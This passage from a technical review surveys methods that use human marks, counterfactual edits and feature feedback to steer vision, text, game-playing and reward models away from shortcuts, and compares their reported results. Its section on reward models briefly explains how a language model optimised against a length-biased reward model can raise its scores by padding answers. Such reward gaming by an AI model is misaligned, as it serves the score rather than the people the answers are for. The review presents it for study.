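Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded to the criticism with a method that does depend on the marks. VisFIS adds four objectives to the usual loss, which train the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to be uncertain when given only irrelevant regions, to have small gradients on irrelevant regions, and to match its gradients to the human scores overall.

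They tested it on three datasets whose most common answers differ between the training and test sets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has photographs with known relevant objects, and VQA-HAT uses the human attention maps. They scored only the "other" questions from VQA-HAT, so a change in the balance of "yes" and "no" answers could not raise accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the changed test sets.

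| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no marks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| Wu and Mooney's ranking loss | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The two older losses brought no clear benefit, which fits Shrestha and colleagues' explanation. VisFIS helped on all three datasets, but random marks made it worse than training on labels alone, so its gain depends on marking the right regions. The 10-point gap between good and random marks on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of good marks, because part of it comes from the harm done by random marks. The fairer comparison is with hiding random regions, which needs no marks, and the gain over that was 4.7 points.

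Poor input data may have hidden some of the benefit in earlier work. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had correctly supplied all the information needed for an answer in only 30% of their GQA training questions. A model cannot learn to use an object that is missing from its input. The usual method, which matches marks to regions by overlap alone, also labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were.

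They added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything. When the usual answers differed between training and testing, VisFIS improved accuracy by 6.3 points over a model trained on the same repaired data, compared with 1.7 points with the original data. HINT improved accuracy by 1.6 points with the repaired data but lowered it by 1.1 with the original data. With the repaired data, VisFIS scored 68.8% when the marks matched objects by identity and 66.4% when they matched only by overlap, which is further evidence that the accuracy of the marks matters.

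### Chest X-rays and misleading heat maps

If corrections work by moving a model's attention to the right place, models with better heat maps should also do better on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this on chest X-rays with two planted correlations. In one dataset, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital collection and 90% of those without came from another. In the other, pneumonia was correlated with the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. They reversed each correlation in the test images.

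They compared several ways of using masks of the relevant region. GradMask penalises gradients outside the region, much like the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises any resulting change in the network's internal features. The adversarial method trains a second network to use those features to tell shuffled images from normal ones, and trains the classifier to prevent this. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between the input-gradient map and the mask, where 1 is perfect.

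| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The best classifiers often had poor heat maps. On the view data, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly, and GradMask had the best overlap but classified no better than chance. In a simpler test with drawn crosses and a box in the corner as the confounder, heat maps and accuracy improved together.

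One likely reason is that the confounder in the X-rays has no clear location. A different scanner or view changes the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a mask around the lungs cannot remove the confounder. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do nothing about confounders inside the mask. They also chose settings on validation images with the reversed correlation, so the AUC gains are optimistic. Without a planted correlation, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart data and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia data.

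Ying and colleagues' results suggest another reason. Across four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, agreement with human marks was correlated with correct answers only when the explanation was faithful, meaning that it identified regions that affected the output. The chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement to 90% at the highest among the most faithful explanations, but barely changed among unfaithful ones. Unfaithful explanations cannot fully account for the X-ray results, because ActDiff's overlap on the view data also fell when Viviano and colleagues measured it by covering parts of the image and recording the change in output.

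Newer explanation methods have not solved the problem. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer questions such as whether a red circle is left of a blue pentagon, and another on data where looking for red circles was enough to answer correctly. Widely used methods for explaining models of images and text failed to distinguish the two models.

### Rewarding the right region or penalising the wrong one

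*Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared marks on the object with marks on a decoy square, using small pictures of clothing. The square appeared in a random corner of the picture in one version of the data, and in a corner that depended on the class in the other. Software supplied perfect marks, and training used a loss based on Grad-CAM.

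Marking the squares was better on most measures. With class-dependent corners, the overlap between heat map and object was 0.21 without marks, 0.44 with the object marked and 0.70 with the square marked. Accuracy was 88.0%, 84.5% and 86.2%, respectively.

Hagos and colleagues conclude that marking spurious regions is more valuable, and they consider the better heat maps worth the loss of accuracy. But the model without marks was the most accurate on both versions. In Teso and Kersting's experiment with decoy clothing, an uncorrected network was only 48% accurate, so the squares evidently did much less harm in Hagos and colleagues' test images. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind of mark better removes a harmful shortcut.

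Ying and colleagues found the opposite. On CLEVR-XAI, penalising gradients on irrelevant regions raised accuracy on the changed test set by 2.1 points, while aligning the gradients with the human scores raised it by 4.8. The location of the shortcut may explain the difference. Marking a visible patch identifies exactly what the model should ignore. But there is no patch to mark when the shortcut is in the wording of the question, so a loss that encourages the model to use the relevant objects addresses the problem more directly.

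### The control that a convincing study needs

A study of corrections should also train the same method, tuned just as carefully, on marks that are equally large and numerous but in the wrong places. Training on the true marks should outperform both this control and the best method that uses no marks, since wrong marks can do harm. The test should break the link between confounder and label without letting a model gain just by giving its usual answers less often. The experiments with arbitrary masks and a random teacher described earlier showed that such controls matter outside question answering too.

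Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, used a control of this kind when studying a modern vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared three ways of training it to answer questions about medical scans: with answers alone, with added examples asking it to draw boxes around organs, and with the same examples but shuffled boxes. On the scan dataset SLAKE, they scored yes/no and one-word answers separately from descriptive ones.

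| Training | Box overlap | Short answers | Descriptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | no boxes | 77.1% | 80.0% |
| Shuffled boxes added | 0.02 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| True boxes added | 0.39 | 78.4% | 83.0% |

True boxes taught the model to locate organs, with an overlap that was still 0.36 on images it had not seen in training, but they did not clearly improve its answers. The shuffled boxes gave better short answers, and a second run with answers alone scored 80.1% and 83.0%, at least as good as the run with true boxes. On another dataset, VQA-RAD, true boxes gave slightly lower scores than shuffled ones. The study did not plant a shortcut, so it does not test whether boxes can remove one, but it repeats the earlier pattern of a model learning something from the marks without answering better.

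Random boxes can also serve as a control when a model receives boxes along with the question. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), random boxes lowered accuracy on a test of fine visual detail, while correct boxes raised it. This shows that the model uses the boxes it receives, but not whether training on boxes changes what the model relies on when it receives none.

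## Marked and edited words in text classification

Words are easier to alter than pixels, because a film review can still be readable after someone deletes or replaces a phrase. Teso and Kersting made copies of newsgroup posts and altered words that should not affect the label. Most researchers working on text have instead asked annotators about the words that should affect it, which the annotators either mark or rewrite until the label changes.

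### Deleting the phrases that justify a label

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers marked the phrases that justified the label in 1,800 of the reviews, an average of between eight and nine per review. For every marked phrase, a program made a contrast example, a copy of the review without that phrase.

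Deleting a relevant phrase removes some of the evidence for the label but doesn't make the opposite label correct. The program therefore gives a contrast example no label of its own. It only requires the classifier, a support vector machine, to be less sure of the copy than of the original:

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu$$

Here $x$ lists the words in the original review, $v$ lists those in the contrast example, $w$ holds the classifier's weights, and $y$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The number $\mu$ is the smallest acceptable drop in the score. Training penalizes violations of the constraint rather than forbidding them, because annotators sometimes mark phrases that carry little information.

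Suppose someone marks the word "superb" in a positive review, and each word counts as 1 if it is present. Deleting "superb" lowers the score by that word's weight, so with $\mu$ = 0.5 the weight must be at least 0.5. Ordinary training only requires the whole review to score high enough, and a large weight on a popular actor's name could achieve that. In a linear model, the left side of the constraint is the phrase's occlusion attribution, the same quantity that Michiels and colleagues let experts set. The method uses altered copies to set a minimum for this attribution. It runs on existing software without changes, because dividing by $\mu$ turns the constraint into an ordinary training example, $(x - v)/\mu$, with the label $y$.

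With 1,600 training reviews, the marks raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. Marking roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed, so 800 marked reviews took about as long as 1,600 with only labels. The 800 marked reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, only slightly better than the 88.5% from 1,600 unmarked ones. Marking half of a large collection seems a better use of annotators' time than marking all of a small one.

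The unmarked text was also useful, since a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. Because the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, the experiment shows that marks help a model learn from fewer examples, but not that they stop it from relying on a shortcut. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) later replaced the contrast examples with a statistical model of how an annotator chooses which phrases to mark.

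### Rewriting a review until its label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to make counterfactual edits to reviews. Each edit had to make the opposite label correct, keep the review coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. For example, a worker might change "This horror film has a dreadful script" to "This horror film has a brilliant script".

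Both the original and edited versions go into the training set. "Horror" appears in each, once with a negative label and once with a positive one, so it can't help a model tell them apart. In a linear model, the difference between the two versions' scores is the weight of "brilliant" minus the weight of "dreadful". When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear model on the original reviews alone, "horror" was among the most negative words and "romantic" among the most positive. Training on both versions broke these associations, although nobody had listed genre as a confounder.

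The dataset has 2,440 original reviews, each with one rewritten version. Of these, 1,707 are for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. A rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy on the original test reviews and the second is accuracy on the rewritten ones.

| Training reviews | Linear support vector machine | BERT |
|---|---|---|
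| 1,707 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,707 rewritten | 58.3% / 91.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| 1,707 of each | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,414 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% / 60.9% | 93.2% / 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 rewritten | 87.8% / 76.2% | 93.2% / 93.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which use the same number of reviews. The edits raised the linear model's score by 33 points on rewritten reviews and lowered it by 1.4 on original ones. BERT, already pretrained on a large amount of other text, had less room to improve.

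The rewritten test reviews favour the method because the same group of workers wrote them and may have habits that a model can learn. BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test, and training on the edits helped there too. With equal amounts of training data, the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

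A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), replaced words with random ones to check whether people had identified the right words. Noise in the words that people had identified as relevant lowered a linear model's accuracy by about 11 points on the original kind of review and by about 29 on Yelp. Noise in all the other words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on the original kind but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. One would expect this pattern if the other words contained cues that work only in the original collection. The follow-up also found that human edits worked better than automatic rewrites by software that changes a text's style.

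### The difference between two versions as a gradient target

Mixing the two versions into one training set discards the information about which original belongs to which edit. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the pairing in an added loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{g\cdot d}{\|g\|\,\|d\|}\right)$$

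An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers. The vector $d$ is the difference between the two versions, here the positive one minus the negative one, and $g$ is the input gradient of the positive score. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $d$ and $g$, so the added loss is zero when the positive score rises fastest in the direction of the edit.

Suppose an encoder gives each review one number for tone and one for genre, and an edit changes the tone from −1 to 1 while the genre stays the same. The change in the encoding, $d$, is then (2, 0). A model with gradient (3, 0) has an added loss of 0. A model with gradient (3, 4), which is more sensitive to genre than to tone, has a cosine of 0.6 with $d$ and an added loss of 0.4.

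The method combines the two routes, since the edited copy is a new training example and its difference from the original serves as a correction to the model's explanation. Like the penalty of Ross and colleagues, it discourages gradients on whatever the person left unchanged. It also rewards a gradient on what the person changed, without specifying how large that gradient should be, because the cosine depends only on direction. The method adds two backward passes per batch.

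A simple model trained on both the original and rewritten film reviews scored 82.0% on the originals and 88.7% on the rewritten ones. The added loss raised these scores to 83.8% and 91.2%, and raised scores on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

Teney and colleagues also paired texts at random, a control that the attention-map studies had lacked. On film reviews, random pairs reduced the model to about chance, so the gap between correct and random pairs overstates the value of correct pairs, as with VisFIS.

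The results on sentence pairs are less favourable. Edited data alone lowered accuracy on an outside test set from 46.0% to 42.4%. The added loss raised it to 46.8%, but with random pairs the loss still raised it to 45.7%, so most of the recovery did not depend on correct pairing. The models were also very weak. They scored 44.4% on a three-way task on which BERT reached 73.5% with the same edited data.

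The clearest support comes from photographs from which software had erased one object. Average precision on object combinations that never occurred in training rose from 56.0% to 57.7% with true pairs, but only to 56.1% with random pairs.

### Edited sentence pairs

In the sentence-pair task, natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit pairs from SNLI, a collection based on descriptions of everyday scenes. The workers made four edits to each of 1,666 training pairs, which gave about 8,300 examples including the originals.

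In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that these edits brought no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested the models on MNLI, a collection for the same task that draws on ten other sources of text. Training on the original and edited pairs together did give better results than training on the originals alone.

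One reason may be that the edited set was less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because every edit repeats most of an earlier sentence. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, there is little reason to pay for edits.

The original results for BERT had already suggested this. On ordinary SNLI pairs, BERT scored 77.8% when trained on 8,300 ordinary examples and 73.5% when trained on the edited set. Training on the edited set led to a higher score only on edited test pairs, at 67.1% compared with 55.4%.

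### Edits that leave relevant words unchanged

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to the edits. In one of their examples, the premise is that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows. An editor could make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels, as "horror" did in the reviews, and a model learns to ignore it.

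The argument exposes a weak point in counterfactual edits. An edit proves that the changed words matter, but the unchanged words may matter too.

Joshi and He work this out for a linear model with relevant features and a confounder that are equally informative in training. Let $a$ be the share of the relevant signal that lies in the features people edit. They measure error as the average squared distance from the predictions of an ideal model that ignores the confounder, on test data where the confounder is uninformative. Under their assumptions, this works out as

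$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with edits} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

If people edit everything relevant, $a$ is 1 and the error is zero. If the edited features carry 40% of the signal, the error is 0.21, which is worse than the 0.17 without edits. The two errors are equal at 50%. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%, which doesn't seem to follow from the model as they state it. Edits always remove the confounder in this model, but they increase the error when they also remove more than half of the relevant signal.

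To test the idea on real edits, they sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words, changing a number or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of one type and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training on changed numbers (66.3% compared with 74.4%) and negations (55.0% compared with 69.3%). With the number of examples held constant, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit.

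The harm does not occur in every dataset. On yes/no questions about a passage, models trained on simple word replacements did better than ordinarily trained models on all five types of edit tested.

They also found that edits helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more data, ordinary examples cover more of the relevant features, while editors keep making the same kinds of change. Better pretraining also removed the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

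Edits can strengthen a shortcut. Natural language inference models tend to treat words like "not" as a sign of contradiction, and many editors create a contradiction by inserting such a word, so negation was even more closely tied to contradiction in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, models trained on edited data had an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had found a similar drop.

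Later work responded mainly by making broader edits. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) generates altered questions automatically and deliberately varies many aspects of their meaning. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the rule that edits must be minimal and used a language model to write looser variations on film reviews. In some settings, training on these variations gave better results than training on the human edits. But looser rewrites show less clearly which words determine the label, so part of the gain may come from more varied text.

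Another response was to change how training uses the pairs. *PairCFR* (2024) does this with contrastive learning, which trains a model to give examples with different labels distinct representations, even when they share most of their words.

### Finding shortcuts with a language model

Counterfactual edits require people to rewrite thousands of texts, and editors may add shortcuts of their own. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, remove people from the process. Their program looks for possible shortcuts, checks whether a trained classifier relies on them, and then retrains it:

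1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It writes each as a rule that a computer can run on any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the rules that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the training data.
3. GPT-4o edits examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The rule itself confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label.
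4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops after the edits, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.
5. The rules sort the training data into groups, and a standard method for balancing groups retrains the classifier.

The edits in step 3 are counterexamples, like CAIPI's copies, but they test the classifier instead of training it. The test matters because a model may not rely on a pattern in the data. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of words like "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, although that combination was strongly associated with contradiction.

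For the inference task, Ravuru and Srivastava used HANS to measure the effect of retraining. HANS is a test of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often don't have the same meaning. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, though results varied considerably between runs. This method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the shortcut patterns, so the classifier gains less from learning them. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about four points.

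They also tested the procedure on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers often learn to treat the mention of a religion or an ethnic group as a sign of toxicity. Retraining BERT's last layer with groups made from the rules raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups based on human labels. The rules covered six of the eight identities in those labels, missing "male" and "female".

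The retraining method affects which errors remain. Compared with simple word statistics, using the rules to train against a shortcut model made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones for each of the eight groups. A forum moderator would need to decide whether it is worse to flag harmless comments or miss toxic ones.

On film reviews, the edits revealed no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns the program could test. This makes sense because the words most strongly tied to a label, such as "awful", are the evidence a model should use. A person marking words would not have treated them as shortcuts, although a purely statistical test would have classed them that way.

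The approach is promising for large text collections, but the program can miss shortcuts based on topic and writing style, which are hard to express as rules. Its edits often remove several patterns together, which overstates the effect of each. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label.

### Training attention on marked words

Marked words are also still used, usually as a target for a language model's attention weights. For this purpose, recent papers reverse the usual mask, using 1 for relevant words.

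In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on about 20,000 online posts in which annotators had marked hateful or offensive words. They added a loss term that penalises the squared difference between the model's attention to each word and the annotators' mark for that word. The overlap between the model's attention and the human marks rose from 0.130 to 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy rose only from 69.0% to 69.6%.

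The new highlights did not clearly explain the model's predictions better either. Removing the words with the most attention changed the predictions slightly less than it had for ordinary BERT. The loss acted on only one of the model's 144 attention heads, so the rest of the network could still use other words. Effects on bias were mixed. The model became better at telling toxic posts about identity groups from harmless posts in general, but worse at telling toxic posts from harmless ones when both mentioned such a group.

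Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, investigated when such training helps. They fine-tuned four small language models on six datasets and found no consistent benefit across tasks and models, though BERT improved at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data.

Kamp and colleagues also tested whether sufficiency predicts when marks will help. Sufficiency compares the model's probability for the correct label on the full text with its probability given only the marked words. If the two are equal, the marked words are enough for the prediction. Kamp and colleagues did not find that training benefits most from such marks, perhaps because the model has little left to learn from them.

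A model may be able to match human marks without training on them. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, trained a classifier to score words by their relevance to its own predictions. They used no human marks in training, but the classifier's scores agreed with human marks better than earlier methods' scores did.

*Less Is Moral* (2026) ties a classifier of moral values in text less strictly to the words people mark. The method first trains a selector to predict which words people would mark. The attention on each word is then $(1-\alpha)$ times the model's own attention plus $\alpha$ times the selector's prediction. Training chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so it can reduce the share of the predicted marks if they don't help with the labels.

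In research on large language models, "rationale" now often means a written explanation that the model learns to produce along with its answer. Nobody marks or alters the input in this kind of supervision, but the results are similarly mixed. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that training on such explanations sometimes made performance worse and sometimes made models more reliable. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), only one of the training methods, which computes separate losses for the label and the explanation, consistently did better than training on labels alone. In a single loss over all the words, a long explanation can easily outweigh a one-word label, much as too large a gradient penalty outweighs the cross-entropy.

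## Feedback on relevant features for agents and reward models

Unlike a classifier's training examples, the actions of a game-playing agent don't each come with a correct label, because several actions may be reasonable and their effects may appear much later. A person can still say whether an action was good or bad, and point to the part of the scene that the agent should have based it on. Someone comparing two answers from a language model can likewise say which is better and why.

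### Marking what matters on a game screen

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced EXPAND, a method that combines both kinds of feedback. It trains a deep Q-network, which receives the last four frames of a game and estimates the future reward from each possible action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. At regular intervals, a person watches a replay, judges the actions and draws boxes around the objects that matter. Tracking software keeps the boxes on those objects from frame to frame.

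Suppose a driving agent's estimates are 5 for turning left, 4 for going straight and 3 for turning right. If the person says turning right is good, the loss is 5 − 3, or 2. If the person says turning left is bad, the estimate for left should be at least 0.05 below the next best, so the loss is 5 − (4 − 0.05), or 1.05.

A program then makes five versions of each judged screen, blurring everything outside the boxes by different amounts. The person's judgement applies to these versions too, as a label does to CAIPI's counterexamples. A second loss trains the agent to rate its actions alike on all versions:

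$$\frac{1}{g\,|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\sum_{a}\left|Q(s,a) - Q(f_i(s),a)\right|$$

Here $Q$ is the estimate for action $a$, $s$ is the original screen, $f_i(s)$ is one of its $g$ blurred versions, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. If blurring the scenery lowers the estimate for "straight on" from 4 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the average difference for that version is 1. (The paper's mask is 1 for relevant regions, the opposite of the usual convention here, and its printed formula blurs those regions by mistake.)

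Guan and colleagues chose blurring because a black patch could look like an object in the game. But blurring roughly preserves average brightness, so a large confounder could still be detectable.

They tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi must deliver the right passenger, and on four Atari games: Pong, Asterix, the racing game Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In the main experiments, previously trained agents supplied the judgements and hand-written programs drew the boxes, so the designers decided what mattered. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND needed about 35% less experience and feedback to play almost optimally than methods using judgements alone. In Enduro, it took 80,000 samples to score consistently over 60, while an earlier method took 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent trained without boxes.

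Blurring whole screens did not help and sometimes made results worse, which suggests that the gain depends on keeping the relevant objects sharp. Placing the boxes in the wrong locations would have been a stricter control. None of the games had a planted confounder, so these results show faster learning but not the removal of a shortcut.

Three graduate students then trained agents on Enduro for at most 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes, or 2,405 without in the same time. Both totals probably count frames, since the software applied each response to all the frames shown 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. The agents trained with boxes did clearly better, though each method had only three runs.

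### Attention losses for agents

Guan and colleagues also tried a loss that penalises differences between the agent's attention map and the boxes. Agents trained this way learned no usable strategy in any of the five games. The researchers suggest that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, and that reinforcement learning is too unstable for such a loss. But they took the loss's weight, 0.1, from work on classifiers, and penalty weights transfer poorly between tasks, so the failure may be due more to that weight than to attention losses in general.

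A similar loss did work for agents that learn by copying people. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,160 minutes of actions and eye movements from people playing 15 Atari games. The player's action serves as the label, so training resembles ordinary classification. An added loss makes the network's internal activity strongest where the player looked, and the researchers tuned the weight of this loss.

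They also tested a confounded version of each game that displays the previous action on the screen, so an agent can do well in training by repeating that action. On average, GABRIL scored 27.1% higher than plain copying in the confounded games and 13.0% higher in the normal ones. Across the 15 games, the display lowered the score of plain copying by about 30% on average and GABRIL's by about 22%, so the agents still relied partly on the shortcut. A method using blurred copies of the screen gained only 0.6% over plain copying in the confounded games, the reverse of the ranking that Guan and colleagues found.

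*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) had reported a similar benefit from another gaze loss. When past actions were visible, scores fell by 34.0% with that loss, compared with 47.8% without it. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, however, the same loss produced a gain of only 0.8%.

Recording gaze takes no extra effort from the player, but gaze is not a correction, because the player never sees or objects to the agent's reasons. It also helps only if players don't look at confounders. EXPAND's trainers give feedback deliberately, but they too see only the agent's behaviour, without an attribution. By contrast, the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) names the features it has misunderstood before people demonstrate the task again. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asks people to concentrate on such features when comparing two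 movements.

### How reward models come to favour length

A reward model is a network trained on rankings of a language model's answers so that it can score any answer (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the two answers have scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model gives a probability of $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$ that the first is better, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training raises this probability for the preferred answer. If preferred answers are usually longer or have more bullet points, scoring those features highly reduces the loss, even if the annotators cared only about accuracy. A language model trained to maximize these scores can then raise them by padding its answers.

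### Asking users for their reasons

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the user chooses between two items and says which features determined the choice. The program then swaps the values of the features the user didn't mention and keeps the preference, which makes a counterexample from two items instead of one.

Suppose the items have feature values (0, 1) and (10, 2), and the user prefers the first item because of its first feature. Swapping the second feature's values gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and the first item is still preferred. A linear reward model with weights (0, −1) relies only on the second feature. It ranks the original pair correctly, with scores of −1 and −2, but gets the swapped pair wrong.

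Peng and colleagues tested this on imaginary mushrooms with six features, first with simulated users and then with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. The full method also asked which value of each feature people preferred. It needed fewer comparisons than learning from ordinary preferences did, especially when few features mattered. But the participants applied scoring rules that the researchers gave them, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the reasons for their own preferences. A feature may also matter even if someone doesn't mention it. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that appeared in the comparison.

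Swapping is much harder with text, because a quality such as toxicity can't simply be moved from one answer to another. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to highlight passages they liked or disliked and give reasons. The researchers had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained it, without a reward model, to prefer each version to the one before.

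Feedback on 277 answers produced 1,303 such pairs. In human comparisons, the model trained on these pairs had a chess-style rating of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers. The 95% interval for the gap was wide, from 4 to 247 points. Training on only 277 of the new pairs still gave a rating of 1,620, so the number of pairs explains little of the gain. But CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test rewrites in which the language model chose the passages itself, so much of the benefit could come from the rewriting rather than from people's marks.

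### Changing one quality and labelling ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method in which a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides what matters by listing five important qualities for each question. Gemini then rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse in one quality, or the rejected answer to make it better in one. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. These rewrites are counterfactual edits, since the changed quality is meant to determine which version is preferred.

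One question in the training data asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. In the preferred answer, greenhouse gases trap heat, while in the less accurate version they "make the sky brighter". Both versions contain a similar table, so the layout doesn't show which is better.

Such pairs don't remove a preference for length, because a more complete answer is usually longer as well. Crome therefore also presents the same two answers under an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg, and labels them a tie. Both are now useless, but they still differ in length and style. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

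$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper's combined formula has an extra minus sign that would reward large differences, presumably a slip.)

Unrelated questions let researchers make ties without knowing the confounders. But Srivastava and colleagues say these ties teach a model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers, so a flexible model could still favour bullet points whenever both answers are relevant. They also tried making ties under the original question by rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style. These ties worked best on reWordBench, while unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench.

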